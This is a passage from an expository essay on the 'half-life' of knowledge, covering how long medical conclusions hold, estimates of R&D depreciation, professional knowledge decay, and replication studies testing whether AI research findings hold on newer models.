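### How long medical conclusions last

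Poynard, Munteanu and colleagues (2002), in *Truth Survival in Clinical Research*, collected 474 conclusions from studies of cirrhosis and hepatitis published between 1945 and 1999. A panel of experts judged that, as of 2000, 285 (60%) were still true, 91 (19%) were obsolete and 98 (21%) were false. Poynard and colleagues put the half-life of truth at 45 years.

That name is slightly misleading. Clough (2002) explains in *Keeping up with medical 'truth'* that the obsolete conclusions were still true, but counts them as lost along with the false ones. If the 45-year figure also counts them as lost, truth in the ordinary sense lasts longer than 45 years, since 79% of the conclusions were not false.

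The decline was also very uneven. About 85% of the conclusions from randomised trials and from nonrandomised studies survived for 20 years, but only 26% of all conclusions survived for 50. With a constant half-life of 45 years, those figures would be 73% and 46%. The late drop could be partly noise, because only studies from 1950 or earlier were at least 50 years old when the experts rated them.

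Poynard and colleagues found that conclusions from high-quality studies lasted no longer than those from low-quality ones, contrary to what they had expected. Meta-analyses, which pool results from several studies, did worst, with 57% of their conclusions surviving for 20 years. Among randomised trials, 68% of negative conclusions survived for 50 years, compared with only 14% of positive ones. One reason may be that effective treatments become obsolete when better ones appear, while treatments that never worked don't need replacing. But few randomised trials are 50 years old, so the exact 50-year percentages deserve little weight.

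A conclusion may need revision long before anyone would call it false. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) followed 100 reviews of drugs, devices and procedures published between 1995 and 2005, looking for signals that a review needed updating. Signals included a change in statistical significance or a change of at least 50% in effect size once newer trials were included, as well as important new information, for instance about harm. Half of the reviews had a signal within 5.5 years of publication, and 23% had one within two years.

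These reviews aged at a fairly constant rate, at least early on, since a steady half-life of 5.5 years would give 22% within two years, close to the observed share. If the rate stayed constant, only 8% would be free of signals after 20 years. Yet 57% of the meta-analysis conclusions that Poynard and colleagues examined still held at that age. The two samples differ, but much of the gap must come from the different definitions of loss. If newer trials halve the estimated benefit of a drug, the review needs updating, even though its conclusion that the drug works is still true.

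Some of the ageing happened before publication, and 7% of the reviews already had a signal by then. Within a year of publication, 15% had one, compared with only 4% within a year of the end of the search for trials. Cardiovascular reviews needed updating at 2.7 times the rate of others. Shojania and colleagues made these judgements without specialists in each topic, who might have dismissed some signals or noticed others.

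### How long research keeps earning money

Economists usually express lost value as a yearly depreciation rate. If research loses 20% of its value every year, 80% is left after one year and 64% after two, and its half-life is

$$\frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln 0.8} \approx 3.1 \text{ years}$$

A continuous exponential rate, such as $\lambda$ in the citation model, converts slightly differently. A rate of 0.20 gives $\ln 2/0.20$, or 3.5 years.

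#### Patent renewals

Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, inferred depreciation from the decisions of patent owners. In many countries, owners must pay a fee every year to keep a patent in force, and the fee rises with the patent's age. A sensible owner pays only while the patent earns at least as much as the fee. Suppose that a patent's revenue falls at a rate $\delta$ and the fee rises at a rate $k$. If a few patents are worth a great deal and most are worth little, in the pattern known as a Pareto distribution, the share still in force after $t$ years is

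$$P(t) \propto e^{-\beta(k+\delta)t}$$

where a smaller $\beta$ means that the patents' values are more unequal.

With renewals from a single country, one can estimate only the product $\beta(k+\delta)$. To estimate $\beta$ and $\delta$ separately, Pakes and Schankerman compared four European countries in the 1930s, where renewal fees rose by 8.5% to 14.3% with each year of a patent's age. They estimated $\beta$ at 0.57 and $\beta\delta$ at 0.14, which makes the depreciation rate $\delta$ about 0.25, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.36. The corresponding half-life is 2.8 years, with an interval from 1.9 to 3.9. Earlier researchers had assumed depreciation rates of 0.10 or less.

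Four countries are very few for separating the two effects. Pakes and Schankerman also left out Germany, whose renewals followed a differently shaped curve. But a survey of about 35 companies gave similar results. The companies thought that the results of product research became "virtually obsolete" after nine years on average. If that means revenue had fallen to 10% of its starting level, $\delta$ is 0.26. If it had fallen to 15%, $\delta$ is 0.21, and if it had fallen to 5%, $\delta$ is 0.33.

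#### Company profits

Software companies don't patent everything they develop, so a method based on spending and sales covers more of their research. In *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, Li and Hall (2016) used US industry data for 1987 to 2007. They assumed that companies choose their research budgets to maximise expected profit, that research starts to pay off after two years, and that it earns a normal return of 8.9%. They then solved for the depreciation rate that best explained what companies spent on research.

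The study's results are less settled than the single figure usually quoted suggests. In a later revision, two tables give different rates under the same stated assumptions and basic method. A third set of rates comes from another statistical method, meant to guard against shocks that affect sales and research spending at the same time.

| Industry | Main estimate | Half-life from main estimate | Estimate in the sensitivity table | Other statistical method |
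|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 30.8% | 1.9 years | 40.0% | 33.5% |
| Computers and peripherals | 36.3% | 1.5 years | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| Computer system design | 48.9% | 1.0 year | 26.4% | 25.1% |
| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 2.7 years | 28.4% | 31.3% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 11.2% | 5.8 years | 16.9% | 14.5% |
| Motor vehicles | 73.3% | 0.5 years | 27.7% | 33.1% |

Li and Hall do not explain the difference between the two tables. Perhaps one of them was left over from an earlier version of the model. The difference matters for computing because software research depreciates more slowly than the other two kinds of computing research in the main estimates, but faster in the sensitivity table. In all three columns, computing research loses its private value faster than pharmaceutical research, but the figures support little more than that.

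The estimated depreciation rate also depends heavily on the assumed return. The main estimate for motor vehicles implies that car research loses nearly three-quarters of its value in a year, which is hard to believe. When Li and Hall assumed a return of 1% instead of 8.9%, on the grounds that US carmakers were losing money, the rate fell to 11.9%. In the model, disappointing profits can result either from research that never earned much or from research that soon stopped earning.

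Earlier estimates also vary widely with the method. Li and Hall list two that Hall had made for computers and scientific instruments by applying different methods to data from the same 16,750 companies. One method gave a depreciation rate of 31% a year and the other gave −5%, which would mean that research becomes more valuable with age.

#### Asking inventors

de Rassenfosse and Jaffe (2017), in *Econometric Evidence on the R&D Depreciation Rate*, avoided some of these assumptions by using a survey in which inventors estimated the revenue from their inventions. It covered 2,259 Australian patent applications filed between 1986 and 2005. Revenue fell faster in the first two years and then by only 1% to 5% a year. Effective patent protection lowered the rate by one or two percentage points, so patents alone can't explain why the decline was so slow.

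The published version, *Econometric evidence on the depreciation of innovations* (2018), reports a range of 2% to 7% a year, a half-life of roughly 10 to 34 years. The patent renewals implied a half-life of less than three years. Inventors may overestimate how well their inventions are doing, but the renewal method relies on guessing revenue from a decision to pay a fee. The estimates differ too much for 20% or 30% a year to be treated as an established rate at which technical knowledge loses value.

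### The half-life of professional knowledge

The phrase "half-life of knowledge" is usually credited to the economist Fritz Machlup, who wrote about the production of knowledge in 1962. People soon used it to warn professionals that their training would go out of date. In the early 1960s, Time magazine reported an estimate that new engineering graduates had a professional half-life of about ten years. Hoschette (2010), in *The Engineer's Career Guide*, repeats shorter figures from earlier publications: 7.5 years for mechanical engineers and 2.5 for software engineers.

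The software figure is close to Li and Hall's 1.9 years, but this is poor confirmation because an engineer's understanding of algorithms may be just as useful after competitors have copied the employer's product. Hoschette's arithmetic is also a reason for some caution, since it gives an engineer with a five-year half-life 29% of the original knowledge after ten years, when two half-lives would leave 25%.

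Later studies at least describe their methods. For *The Diminishing Durability of Knowledge in Professional Psychology*, Neimeyer, Taylor and Rozensky (2012) ran a Delphi poll, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers after each one. The experts expected the half-life of knowledge in professional psychology to fall from nearly nine years to just over seven within a decade. Their estimates for individual specialties ranged from 3.3 years for psychopharmacology to 19 years for psychoanalytic psychology.

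Neimeyer and colleagues defined the half-life as the time it would take someone who learned nothing new to become about half as knowledgeable because of new developments in the field. Under this definition, knowledge can have a short half-life without any of it becoming false or useless. If a field's stock of knowledge grows by about 10% a year, someone who knew all of it at the start knows only half of it after seven years. Growth shortens this half-life much as it lowers the age of references.

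Another poll shows how much such figures depend on who answers. In *The future of continuing education and lifelong learning in sport psychology professionals*, Quartiroli, Wagstaff and colleagues (2020) invited 40 experts, of whom 27 completed the first round and 16 the last. They chose people who served on continuing education committees, who may be more inclined than most to think that knowledge needs refreshing. They also described the half-life as the time until a professional has lost half of what they learned in training, which is closer to forgetting than to Neimeyer and colleagues' definition.

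The anonymous rounds of a Delphi poll can stop one forceful person from swaying the group, but agreement among experts doesn't make a forecast accurate. To test the forecast, someone would need to give the same professionals an up-to-date exam several years apart and separate the answers they had forgotten from those that had changed.

### Why these estimates differ

A finding can lose its value to its owner, its usefulness to researchers and its truth at different times. Suppose a company discovers how to halve the cost of training a language model. If competitors copy the method within a year, the company loses its advantage, but the method works as well as before and now benefits more people. Researchers might build on it for a decade, or drop it the next year because someone finds a better one. It would still be true that the method halved the cost of training the original model.

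For this reason, de Rassenfosse and Jaffe expect the value of research to society to depreciate more slowly, in general, than its value to the company that paid for it. Pakes and Schankerman also say this may well be true. But an invention's value to the company can last longer if customers keep buying the product for years after better ideas have made the invention useless as a starting point for new research.

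In the studies discussed so far, only medicine and software have both direct estimates of depreciation and citation figures, and the two measures don't cover exactly the same work in either field.

| Field | Direct estimate | Citation figure |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 45 years for conclusions about liver disease; 5.5 years until a systematic review needs updating | Mean reference age of 9.5 years across medicine |
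| Software | 1.4 to 1.9 years for the private value of company research | Cited half-life of 7.8 years for software engineering journals |

Wahle and colleagues' citation figure for medicine is a mean. In the journals that Dorta-González and Gómez-Déniz examined, the median was 56% to 73% of the mean, so the median reference in medicine is probably about five to seven years old. That is close to the time until a review needs updating, but far shorter than the half-life of truth. Reference ages also depend on how fast medicine grows, so the match with review updating could be a coincidence. Someone who used the citation figure to measure truth would expect medical conclusions to fail six to nine times as fast as those about liver disease did.

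In software, the error would go the other way, because company research lost half its private value about four to six times as fast as the journals' cited half-life would suggest. Li and Hall measured profits and Davis and Cochran measured citations to journals, so this gap doesn't show that researchers were citing worthless papers. The two fields show that a citation half-life can be much shorter or much longer than a half-life based on another reasonable measure of lost value.

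### Testing older AI results on newer models

AI researchers can test whether a result still holds by repeating the experiment on a newer model. The clearest example concerns the judges mentioned earlier, which are language models that evaluate other models' answers. Developers use these judges to compare models and as reward models, so their errors can affect how a new system behaves.

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, gave LLM judges questions, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model. The questions came from a set of difficult mathematics problems and a broader set covering 14 subjects. One group of judges was trained on answers from older, weaker models, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and the other on answers from newer, stronger models, which solved 42% to 50%.

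The researchers trained three base models in three ways. On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on older answers did worse on newer ones. This alone doesn't show that the judges had become outdated, because strong models' mistakes may be harder to spot. But eight of the nine judges trained on newer answers did worse on older ones. If newer answers were just harder to judge, both groups should have done worse on them.

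Training judges on newer answers instead of older ones improved their accuracy on newer answers in every case, by up to 7.6 percentage points. These judges were also nearly as good as the old ones at evaluating older answers, and sometimes better. Developers may not need to train a new judge from scratch, because for two of the three base models, training an old judge further on newer answers worked almost as well.

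Singh, Xu and colleagues only simulated the passage of time, so their results give no lifespan in years. None of the older models they compared had more than 9 billion parameters, while three of the five newer ones had between 24 and 70 billion. Some of the loss may therefore come from moving to larger models rather than newer ones, though developers often do both at once.

Advice on writing prompts may also age quickly. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) repeats an earlier experiment by Khojah and others on getting models to write code. In the original results for 195 tasks, adding examples to the prompt raised the share solved on a single attempt from 47.7% to 51.6%. In the replication, it raised the share from 42.3% to 43.6%. The benefit fell from 3.9 percentage points to 1.3, or from about eight tasks to about three, a drop that could well be due to chance.

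Both success rates were also lower in the replication, even though newer models should be better at writing code. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model tested in both studies, fell from 52.2% to 43.4%, although the two figures may not cover the same tasks and prompts. Something other than the age of the techniques probably changed. Comparing a technique's benefit within each study is therefore safer than comparing success rates between studies.

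The original model is often no longer available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) found that 69 of 85 software engineering articles with language-model experiments used OpenAI's services. One study of code translation did not record which version of GPT-4 it used. Another relied mainly on a model that OpenAI later withdrew, and the replicators could not reproduce its results on the one model still available. They suspected that they were using a newer version of that model that needed different prompts. Such a failure may mean that the finding has aged or that it was never reliable.

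*When LLM Architectures Meet Smart Contract Vulnerability Detection* (2026) replicates an earlier study, which found that GPT-4 catches most security flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) but also raises many false alarms. The replication first repeats the experiment with the same prompts, data and measures, then tries models from other families. If a finding fails the first step, it was unstable or poorly documented. If it passes the first step but fails the second, it was probably specific to GPT-4. OpenAI had scheduled the original GPT-4 versions for shutdown in 2026, so researchers have limited time to carry out the first step.

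Social scientists face the same issue when they use language models in their research. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls a finding robust if it holds across different models. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) argues that findings about GPT-4 don't automatically apply to Claude or LLaMA, because differences in training can make models behave differently on the same tasks. A finding that holds for GPT-4 but fails for a rival released in the same month hasn't become outdated, so researchers need to compare successive generations of models to measure ageing.

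Researchers could measure how quickly machine learning findings stop holding by adapting Poynard and colleagues' method. They would sample papers from one year, decide in advance what counts as success, and repeat each paper's main comparison on every later generation of models. For a safety paper, success might mean that a change in training still reduces false claims, even if by a different amount. If a new generation arrived every year and 80% of the surviving findings held in each one, the half-life would be 3.1 years. Researchers could then track citations to the same papers to see whether papers whose findings fail lose citations sooner than the rest.
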